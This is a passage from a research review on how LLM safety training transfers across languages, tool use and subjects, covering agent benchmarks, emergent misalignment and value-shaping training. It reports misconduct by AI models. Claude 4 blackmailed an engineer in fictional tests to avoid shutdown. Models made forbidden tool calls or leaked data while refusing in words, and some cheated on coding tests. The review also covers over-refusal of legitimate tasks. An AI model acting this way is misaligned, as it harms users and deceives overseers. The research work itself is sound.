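4. Add a penalty that shrinks as σ₁ grows relative to the rest: −log(e^(σ₁/τ) / Σ e^(σⱼ/τ)), where τ controls how sharply the penalty reacts.

With two languages and τ set to 1, two unrelated vectors have singular values of 1 and 1 and a penalty of 0.69. If the vectors are identical, the values are 1.41 and 0 and the penalty is 0.22.

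This is close to a standard method of domain adaptation. If the model represents English and Swahili requests in the same way, the rules it could learn from those representations can't treat them very differently, so the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound shrinks.

Bu and colleagues tested the consistency penalty on Qwen-2.5-7B. Ordinary DPO raised the share of safe answers from 93.3% to 99.4% in English and from 53.3% to 70.6% in Bengali, but only from 6.1% to 7.2% in Swahili. With the penalty added, Swahili reached 92.8% and the average over ten languages rose from 66.4% to 95.9%. *MPO*, which had worked well for Llama, left Qwen's Swahili figure at 4.4%, so a method's success on one model may not carry over to another.

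The added training included no Swahili answers, so Qwen must already have been able to give safe ones, and the problem lay in how it represented the requests. This is consistent with Qwen failing to detect the harm in them, though matching Swahili to English could also have improved its understanding of Swahili.

Researchers have tested over-refusal much less thoroughly than safety. On XSTest, an English test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the pathway repair lowered refusals for Gemma and Llama but raised them from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3-8B. The same researchers found that the repaired models almost never refused multilingual exam questions, but few exam questions sound dangerous. The three main test sets that Bu and colleagues used measure safety and general knowledge, so a model that refused every sensitive question in Swahili would do very well on them. Of the groups behind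 these repairs, only Neuwinger and colleagues ran a broad multilingual test of over-refusal, and they found a large increase for Olmo.

The repairs also helped in languages that weren't in the training data. Neuwinger and colleagues found similar gains in those languages and the ones they had trained on. Miao and colleagues left Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali out of training one at a time, and Gemma-2 9B's average harmful-answer rate in the omitted language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9%.

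The domain-adaptation account predicts that examples will help mostly in the domain they come from, so this result counts somewhat against the account. Its defenders can reply that a model trained in many languages has learned that the language of a request doesn't matter, which training in English alone could never teach it. Gemma was also an easy case, since it answered less than 14% of harmful requests in each of the five languages before training. A harder test would be to leave out a language like Tajik, in which a model initially answers nine in ten harmful requests.

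## From chat to tool calls

A model still answers a translated request in words. Many models now also work as agents, which can act by using tools. The developer gives the model a list of these tools, such as functions that search patient records or send payments. To use one, the model writes the function's name and inputs in a fixed format, and other software runs the function.

By the textbook definitions, moving from chat to tool calls changes the task as well as the domain, because the possible outputs now include actions. But the two classes can still be "refuse" and "comply", and the list of tools can count as part of the input. The move is then covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the correct class for a given input does not. For example, the model should refuse a request to open a patient's file without permission, whether or not it has a tool that can open the file.

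### The GAP benchmark

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often a model declines a request in words but makes the forbidden tool call. The study tested six models in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had four or five mock tools and seven improper requests, most of which used a known trick, such as asking the model to play a character who ignores the rules. Fixed rules, not an AI judge, determined which calls were forbidden.

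Each request ran under three system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions to the model. The first was neutral, the second told the model to check that an action was authorised, and the third urged it to use its tools. The table gives the results in that order. A run counts towards the last column if the model attempted a forbidden call but its final message refused the request and revealed no private data.

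| Model | Forbidden call | Forbidden call and written refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% / 5% / 26% | 2% / 1% / 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% / 27% / 84% | 21% / 7% / 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% / 43% / 76% | 4% / 5% / 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% / 62% / 50% | 4% / 7% / 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% / 36% / 75% | 8% / 6% / 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% / 40% / 85% | 7% / 4% / 8% |

Most forbidden calls came without such a refusal. The mismatch was most common in GPT-5.2, which, when urged to use its tools, refused in 266 runs but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The figure for Claude was 7%. Claude's rates were low partly because it often didn't use tools at all. With the neutral prompt, it made no calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, every model kept to permitted calls in just 11% to 24% of those runs.

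The order of events makes the mismatch harder to interpret. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, which came after all the calls, so a model that opened a file, saw private data and then declined to share it counts as a failure. They reply that the query itself is the violation. They also note that 167 of the 219 mismatches under the cautious prompt involved a single forbidden call, so they think exploration is an unlikely explanation. But we would expect a model that checks the file before deciding to look once and then refuse.

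Their explanation is that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the words. In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message while putting the private data into a tool call. But the separation can't be complete, because adding three cautious sentences to the system prompt cut GPT-5.2's forbidden calls from 69% to 27%. One of Claude's failures also looks more like the result of a bad argument than of a tool process working on its own. The model's reasoning identified the request as manipulation, then concluded that it could try to read the passwords and leave the access controls to allow or block the attempt.

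### Requests refused in chat

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested transfer directly by comparing the same requests with and without tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had three versions: ordinary chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools plus extra pressure to comply. They counted how many of the harmful requests that a model had refused in ordinary chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools. The last column shows the share of unsafe calls that they later reversed by changing the model's activations.

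| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusal in chat | Same, under pressure | Unsafe calls reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 90% |

Refusal in chat was a poor predictor of conduct with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe call afterwards. Command R's figure was low, but the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

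Some failures suggest confusion about what a tool call is. In one run, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a search for a privileged legal file and would not carry it out, but it had already made the call. A model that treats the call as an illustration needs to learn what calls do, which is different from learning to avoid harm.

Gupta and colleagues also measured the refusal direction, which they calculated from harmful and harmless chat requests, as Arditi and colleagues had. Just before the reply began, the signal along this direction was weaker with tools than in chat for every model except Llama. A weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls in all five models. In comparisons between a run with an unsafe call and a run without one, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

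They then restored the signal to its level on the matching chat request. In four of the models, this reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model stopped calling tools rather than making a safer call. Gemma's 90% reversal rate has the same explanation and is based on a small number of unsafe runs. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model calls a tool much more than which call it makes.

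Most of the unsafe calls therefore need another explanation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that refusal may also depend on other directions, layers or tokens. They also may not have found the right direction in every model, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat, when it should have made them refuse less. The prompts with tools also named the tools, while the chat prompts did not, so some of the effect could come from the wording.

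Wording can't fully explain why models behave differently in chat and with tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares responses to identical prompts with and without a payment tool. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger one. In chat, Llama 3.1 70B never advised breaking the rules. With the tool, it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. When asked to move $2,000, it declined in chat but made two $1,000 payments with the tool.

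In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test for agents, and changed the setting one step at a time. A system prompt that encouraged tool use but offered no tools had no consistent effect. When the relevant tools appeared in the prompt, all eight models refused less, even though they were instructed to answer in ordinary prose. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 55%, and then to 10% when the model was told to act.

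A direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat still did so with tools present, correctly ranking a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request 76% to 91% of the time. But a harm signal strong enough for a refusal in chat was often too weak for one with tools. Chua and colleagues had found a similar pattern with role-play prompts. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell which stage of training caused the difference.

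### What Claude 4's training left out

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional workplaces where they could act on their own. Some of them, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes of this conduct in its own models. Safety training may have accidentally rewarded it, training on other skills may have had a bad side effect, or the safety training may have had a gap.

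They think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training was chat without tools. They suggest that where this training gave too little guidance, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AIs in such stories tend to. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 did worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, as if part of its safety training applied only to an AI named Claude.

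They also found that bad conduct fell during reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence against the other two causes. This is good evidence that harmlessness training did not reward blackmail. It is weaker evidence against side effects from training other skills, because that run used only harmlessness exercises and left out the coding and mathematics that might have caused them.

If the gap was the cause, making the old exercises look more like agent work should help. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions to chat exercises in which a user asks for something harmful, leaving the user's message unchanged. The tools were useless for the request, and a human was still present throughout. When they mixed these exercises with the originals, the model improved faster on tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

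Listing tools in training prompts may help even if the model never uses them, because it separates two rules the model could learn, "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests when the prompt lists no tools". Both produce the same response on every exercise without tools, so training on those exercises doesn't favor the first. When a harmful request appears beside a list of tools and refusing still earns the reward, only the first rule works. The results from Rodríguez and colleagues make this explanation plausible, since merely showing tools to a model was enough to make it refuse less. Other training may have made the problem worse if it taught the model that a list of tools means there is a job to finish.

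Kutasov and colleagues also made the system prompts longer and more varied, so the tool definitions may account for only part of the gain. They describe the gain as "small but significant".

The improvement also extended well beyond the added examples. In those examples the model refused a user's harmful request, while the tests required it to avoid committing a crime on its own initiative. This transfer supports the view that values are dispositions, as does a related finding that chats in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas improved its conduct with tools, even though those chats contained no tool calls.

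### A coverage gap or a missing value?

On one reading, these failures come from a gap in the training data that more varied data will close. Training on tool use does reduce them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, fine-tuned small models on harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools, then tested them on AgentHarm. Ministral-8B's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from 0% to 79.5%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 21.6% to 85.8%. Their refusal rates on harmless tasks rose from 0% to 2.8% and 5.7%, respectively. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained agents to check each plan and to treat refusal as one of their possible actions, which cut harmful behaviour by up to half.

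Some recent models show little or no gap between chat and tool calls. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls on any of the requests. By contrast, in half of the cases where Llama-4-Scout made a substantive tool call, it carried out the harmful action while refusing or objecting in words.

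On the other reading, a model can learn to refuse in words without learning the value behind the refusal. A person who won't help with fraud doesn't need to be taught separately not to describe it and not to commit it. If a model does need separate training, its chat training probably taught it a way of talking. A model can also avoid using a tool without holding the value. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave models harmful requests and a tool for fetching a relevant web page. Mistral-7B declined to fetch the page in 92% of cases, but in nearly two thirds of those it gave a harmful answer from memory.

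The same study includes the most direct test of whether refusing in words carries over to actions. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned seven small models on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary answers, none of which contained tool calls. In three models, harmful tool calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while harmless calls stayed at 95% or more, so words and actions can't be entirely separate. But the other four models either used tools less often for harmless requests or began to produce broken output, and each model was fine-tuned only once.

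The two readings are therefore less opposed than they seem. Many of the older and smaller models had learned something closer to a habit of speech than a value, and the gap in their training data explains this well. Filling the gap clearly changes their conduct, but it is harder to tell from refusal rates whether it gives them the value, because a model can score well just by refusing to act.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in GPT-5.5, which blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in the study by Bonás and colleagues, where it completed all 110 runs of legitimate tasks and none of their harmful counterparts. A model that cares about harm should behave like this, although the comparison covers only 11 pairs of tasks, and their harmful versions were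 meant to be obviously wrong.

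## Training in one subject that changes conduct in others

The experiments with tense, rewriting, translation and tools all showed training that didn't generalize far enough. In other experiments, training on one subject changed a model's conduct on subjects absent from its training data. The domain-adaptation account has trouble explaining these results. It predicts that a model trained on bad code will write bad code, but not that it will give dangerous advice to someone who says they are bored.

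### Insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer simple programming requests with code containing security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and the answers didn't disclose. Afterwards the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

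They also trained a copy of the model on secure code, and only the copy trained on insecure code became misaligned. The comparison is necessary because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety a little. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) therefore defines the effect as the difference between the two copies. In one of the paper's tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 had to finish a sentence about what it would do if somebody betrayed its trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would go after the person with a gun.

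Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model trained on the same insecure code does not become broadly misaligned if the user in each example explicitly asks for insecure code. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the change, and it also mattered that the model was giving people something harmful they hadn't asked for.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards for producing interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein report a rate of 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate, and it is still high for a model whose training data contained only code.

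Emergent misalignment appears mainly in answers to harmless questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also gave their misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong change. A developer who measured only refusals could miss the problem.

### How reliable is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each one twice with different random settings. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times. Both were among the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned once.

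Misalignment also appeared late in training. In the seven runs where it occurred, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before their other conduct became measurably worse. Stopping training at that point would have avoided most of the misalignment, so Schreiber and Goldstein regard the effect as a product of overtraining.

Other repairs may be less complete than they look. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that three common repairs each reduced the bad conduct in tests, but some of it still appeared in response to particular triggers, including entirely innocent prompts.

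Rao and colleagues found a different reason for caution when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. Recovery looked easy at first, since forty safe examples removed most of the misconduct and the model kept behaving well even when the risky training resumed.

Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. Length may have mattered partly because longer answers contain more text to learn from.

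This is a serious problem for claims about how quickly one can reverse emergent misalignment. It is less of a problem for the claim that the effect exists, since Rao and colleagues reproduced it and say their results don't show that it is absent. Their main results also come from one model and one kind of advice.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to produce misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they trained another copy on the same questions with good answers, and the misconduct of these copies hardly changed. Practice in the subject was therefore not the cause. But the good and bad answers may also have differed in length or tone, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out superficial causes like these.

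In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public forum. The most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, as expected, but the most upvoted answers also produced it, to a lesser degree. Popular chemistry answers don't seem immoral, so the cause may be that forum posts are blunt, or that training on them weakened some of the model's earlier safety training.

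Training on bad advice in everyday subjects has a more dependable effect than training on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of unrelated prompts after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 did significantly worse on their alignment test.

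### Broad but uneven

Zhang and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "broad (yet uneven)". In one set of results, the average harmlessness score ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question.

Domingues and colleagues measured the unevenness across eight kinds of misconduct, using about 400 test items for each and leaving out items from the subject of the training data. They expressed each change as a share of the largest increase possible, the same formula that Ivanova used for refusals in Tajik and Bashkir. For example, a rise in deception from 60% to 77% is 17 of a possible 40 percentage points, or about 0.43. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models. The last column covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

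| Model | All eight kinds | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive but changed little otherwise, so its average alone makes the training appear to have had little effect. The deception figures need some care because the models already deceived in 46% to 70% of cases before training, and the formula magnifies changes that start from a high rate. Ministral's large scores may partly reflect lost ability, since it also did 6.7 points worse on general tests.

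Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest the reason is their fine-tuning method, which adjusts only some parts of a network and left much of this model's unusual design untouched. The result could instead mean that newer models are more resistant to such changes.

Some of the unevenness matches how similar the training data is to the test. Reckless medical advice is closer to questions about harm than insecure code is, and training on it damaged more of Schreiber and Goldstein's models. Training GPT-4o on their insecure code raised deception by 23.1 points and their general measure of misalignment by 13.4. They suggest that hiding a flaw from a user is itself a kind of deception.

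Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern inside two Qwen models. Before any harmful training, they compared the models' activations on each test question with those on the training questions. Fine-tuning then changed the activations in more similar ways on questions that had overlapped more with the training set. The earlier activations also predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how well the models later behaved on different questions.

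In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained two small models to stop refusing in one area, either cybersecurity or general safety, and found that refusals could also fall in unrelated areas such as bias. An area was more likely to be affected if the model's early layers represented it similarly to the trained area. Adding a small amount of data from the affected areas restored most of the lost refusals.

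These findings let defenders of the domain-adaptation account reply that insecure code and bad advice about life may be close domains. In Ben-David and colleagues' theory, two domains can look different and still be close if the rules that a program could learn treat them alike. The reply would be circular if the spread were the only evidence of closeness, but Zhang and colleagues took their measurements before the harmful training. Their forecast accounts for up to half of the variation, which is a reasonable start.

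Domain adaptation can explain why training in one subject changes conduct in others only if the relevant domains are not subjects such as medicine or programming. Undisclosed security flaws resemble bad life advice in some way other than vocabulary.

### Good conduct taught through health questions

If bad conduct can spread from one subject to others, good conduct might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations to test each trait in 12 subjects. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

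In one health conversation, a user writing a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. Under the criteria, the model earns reward for plainly retracting the claim, not inventing references, and making only statements the user can check.

Reinforcement learning changes a model in many ways at once, so Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. They trained the baseline only on OpenAI's standard mixture of tasks. For the other model, they used 95% of the computation on the standard mixture and 5% on the new conversations, so any systematic difference between the two models should come from that 5%.

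In the strictest test, all the new conversations were about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. The average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and so was one of the two declines. The table shows four of the results, where higher scores mean better conduct.

| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training |
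|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance. The coding result is more striking, because a model trained in good conduct only through conversations about health became much less likely to cheat at programming.

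Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, leaving health and science out of the new conversations. The resulting model improved on health and mental-health evaluations, including some that use criteria written by physicians. A model trained on conversations from all 12 subjects did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, by an average of 9.1 points, and significantly worse on three. It improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used material from real conversations with OpenAI's products, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

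To test whether the conversations or the reward had made the difference, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations from all 12 subjects but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model trained with the original reward had improved significantly on seven. Conversations about difficult situations were not enough without a reward for the traits. Nobody repeated this check with the health conversations alone.

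The disposition account fits these results more naturally, because domain adaptation could explain them only by treating conduct in medicine and conduct in programming as one domain. The health-only experiment changed the subject but not really the trait, since retracting a doubtful medical claim and declining to fake a test result are both forms of honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their evaluations may share such features with the training data and regard this as part of their hypothesis. They also found some correlation between models' scores on different alignment evaluations.

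### Does the good conduct last?

Jagadeesh and colleagues next took the model trained on all 12 subjects and tried to undo its training. They first used prompts telling it to play a particular character, and averaged its scores on five health and mental-health evaluations.

A prompt to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's score from 0.395 to 0.144. The trained model's score fell less than half as much, from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt designed to produce forbidden mental-health advice lowered the trained model's score by 0.032 and the baseline's by 0.211. A prompt to act as a careful medical adviser raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the training hadn't simply made the model unresponsive to instructions about character.

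The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, the kind of training that can cause emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each score fell. HealthBench is a test of medical answers, and the Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

| Evaluation | Model before RL | Model after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
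| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Model Spec compliance | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models became much worse at medicine, as the fine-tuning had trained them to. In the model with beneficial-trait RL, however, much less of the damage spread beyond medicine.

Jagadeesh and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. The left-hand column shows a model before reinforcement learning (RL), not the baseline trained with the same amount of computation. A long course of ordinary RL might have made the model just as resistant. The prompting experiment did use that baseline, so it is better evidence that the traits themselves made a difference.

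In other studies, good initial conduct gave models little protection. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial conduct deteriorated more after training on insecure code, even after accounting for model size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a similar result from Tice and colleagues, who added documents about well-behaved AI systems to pretraining. All four of their model versions, including the best behaved, showed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. If the beneficial traits do protect a model, the protection must come from something that ordinary tests of good conduct don't measure.

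### A character that acts everywhere

Marks and colleagues offer the persona selection model as an explanation for why training a language model on code or health would affect its conduct in other subjects. To predict the next word in a novel or a forum argument, a model has to learn how different sorts of people talk and act. Pretraining therefore teaches it a large repertoire of characters, or personas. Post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

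On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. For a given example, Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example then makes the Assistant more like that character.

A calculation shows how the evidence could add up. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is conscientious rather than malicious, and that a malicious programmer hides a security flaw in half of their answers while a conscientious one leaves one by mistake in 1%. The malicious programmer is then 50 times as likely as the conscientious one to write an answer with a hidden flaw.

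1. Before training, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is 1%.
2. After one flawed answer, the odds are 50 to 99, which is a probability of about 34%.
3. After two, they are 2,500 to 99, or about 96%.

If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, both characters are equally likely to provide it, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. The persona account thus explains why an explicit request prevents the broad misalignment. Marks and colleagues compare this kind of training to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

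Real fine-tuning is slower and messier than this, and Marks and colleagues think it is probably too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates such probabilities. But their account also covers an odder case, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The only connection is that the same sort of person would use the old bird names and say there are 38 states.

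Evidence also comes from inside the models. Marks and colleagues describe research in which OpenAI found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training had made the model misaligned. Strengthening this feature increased the misconduct, and weakening the feature reduced it. It also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary pretraining text. The misconduct therefore seems to draw on a type of character that the model had already learned in pretraining.

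The persona account explains the OpenAI health results in the same way. A character who retracts an unsupported medical claim, even when doing so is embarrassing, probably would not fake the results of a programming test.

The timing fits this account less well. If a model takes on a bad character because that character best explains the training examples, its general conduct should get worse as it learns the task, or sooner. With insecure code, most of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein studied learned nearly all of the task before their general conduct got worse. They seem to have begun with a narrow habit that spread only with further training. The results for medical advice fit the account better, since general misconduct appeared on average when the models were 39% of the way through learning the task.

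The uneven effects are also puzzling. A wholly malicious Assistant should behave maliciously in every area, but Gemma-4-31B became deceptive without becoming much more dangerous. Defenders of the account can reply that its training selected a deceptive character rather than a generally malicious one. Domingues and colleagues note earlier findings that point this way, in which training on insecure code led to attempts to gain control and violations of privacy, while training on incorrect advice led to harmful recommendations.

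That may be right, but with enough characters to choose from, one can explain any pattern of conduct after seeing it, much as one can explain any failure to transfer by saying that the two domains must have been far apart. The remedy for the persona account is likewise to name the character from the training data and predict the conduct before testing it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour their model explains.

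### A character or a careful style?

A simpler explanation of the health results is that the reward taught the model to answer carefully. Someone writing a good medical answer admits uncertainty, warns about risks and avoids claims they can't support. A model that applied these habits everywhere would do better on many alignment tests without any change of character.

The trained model became more cautious. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the version trained on all 12 subjects fully or partly refused 23.9% of the time on their alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. On everyday conversations, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. In one published example, a user who plans to stop taking a benzodiazepine at home asks only for calm films. The baseline lists films, while the trained model first warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures. The warning is good advice,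 but a habit of caution would also produce it.

To check whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers compared the models only on cases where neither had refused. The trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven of those 20, however, directly measured traits that it had been rewarded for. On the other 13 the average gain was 0.061, and it was very uneven:

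| Evaluation, refusals excluded | Baseline | Beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.613 | 0.610 |
| Not scheming against its developers or users | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Not using tools deceptively | 0.050 | 0.122 |
| Not asking needless questions | 0.260 | 0.352 |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.145 | 0.364 |

The first two rows support the simpler explanation. With refusals excluded, the model was no more honest in its reasoning than before and schemed about as much, even though a change of character should matter most in these evaluations.

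The last two rows are harder to explain by caution. A more cautious model would ask more needless questions, but the trained model asked fewer. On the coding tasks, it refused less often than the baseline and still cheated less. Another published example shows a difference that a more careful tone would not explain. A user wants a program to get a high score on a test of how well it detects abusive comments. The baseline proposes a function that returns a high score, while the trained model proposes to build a working detector and measure its performance.

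Even the coding evidence is not entirely secure. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured cheating on impossible coding tasks again in a separate experiment on whether people could monitor the models. The two models cheated at nearly the same rate (49.7% and 47.3%), which is difficult to reconcile with the large gap in the table.

The other checks don't help much to distinguish character from style. Rewarding general helpfulness didn't reproduce the gains, but it wouldn't teach caution either. The model's resistance to harmful prompts is also ambiguous. It resisted a careless character and accepted a careful one, as we would expect of a model with a strong habit of careful answering.

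Careful style therefore probably explains some of the improvement, especially on deception and scheming, where the gains largely disappear without the refusals. It doesn't easily explain the coding results unless "style" includes not faking a test, and a habit of honest work that carries over from medicine to programming is already close to what people mean by a disposition.

A better experiment would use the same health conversations but reward only careful wording, such as hedges and warnings, whether or not the content was true. If that model also cheated less at programming, style would be enough to explain why the effect spread from health to programming. If it learned to hedge but cheated as much as before, the original reward must have taught more than careful wording.

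## Training on reasons and on documents about values

The model that OpenAI trained on health conversations may have learned either honesty or only a careful style, since both would lead to much the same medical answers. Any set of examples leaves some doubt about which value, if any, explains them. Several research groups have tried to remove that doubt by giving models the reasons for good conduct, either in the examples or in documents that the models train on first.

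### One set of examples, two values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Model Spec Midtraining* by fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B on chats in which the assistant expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Somebody could have these tastes because they favour cheap and widely available things, because they favour American things, or for no further reason.

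The researchers wrote two versions of a model spec, a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. One version based the cheese preferences on affordability and the other on American culture. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers generated many documents about each version and trained one copy of the model on each collection. Midtraining often prepares a model for a subject such as code, but here it taught the reasons for the preferences.

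Both copies then trained on the same cheese chats. The copy with the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy with the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the chats.

Some simple probability shows why the chats couldn't decide between the two values by themselves. After training on them,

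odds of affordability over America = earlier odds × P(chats | affordability) / P(chats | America).

Both values always predict the same choice of cheese, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same no matter how many cheese chats are added. If the documents had set the odds at 9 to 1, they would still be 9 to 1 when the model was asked about cars. The chats can still make both values more likely than having no such value, which may be why documents and chats worked better together.

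Harmlessness raises the same difficulty, since refusals in English can't separate a rule against harm from a rule against harmful requests in English.

It is less certain that documents can reliably settle which value a model learns. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models, as closely as the published materials allowed. They wanted to know whether documents and chats did more together than their separate effects would suggest. If T is how strongly a model shows a value, the extra effect is

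T(both) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither).

Suppose a model picks the cheaper option 40% of the time without training on the chats or the documents, 40% after training on the chats alone, 60% after training on the documents alone and 75% after training on both. The chats alone add nothing and the documents alone add 20 points, but the two together add 35, so the extra effect of combining them is 15 points.

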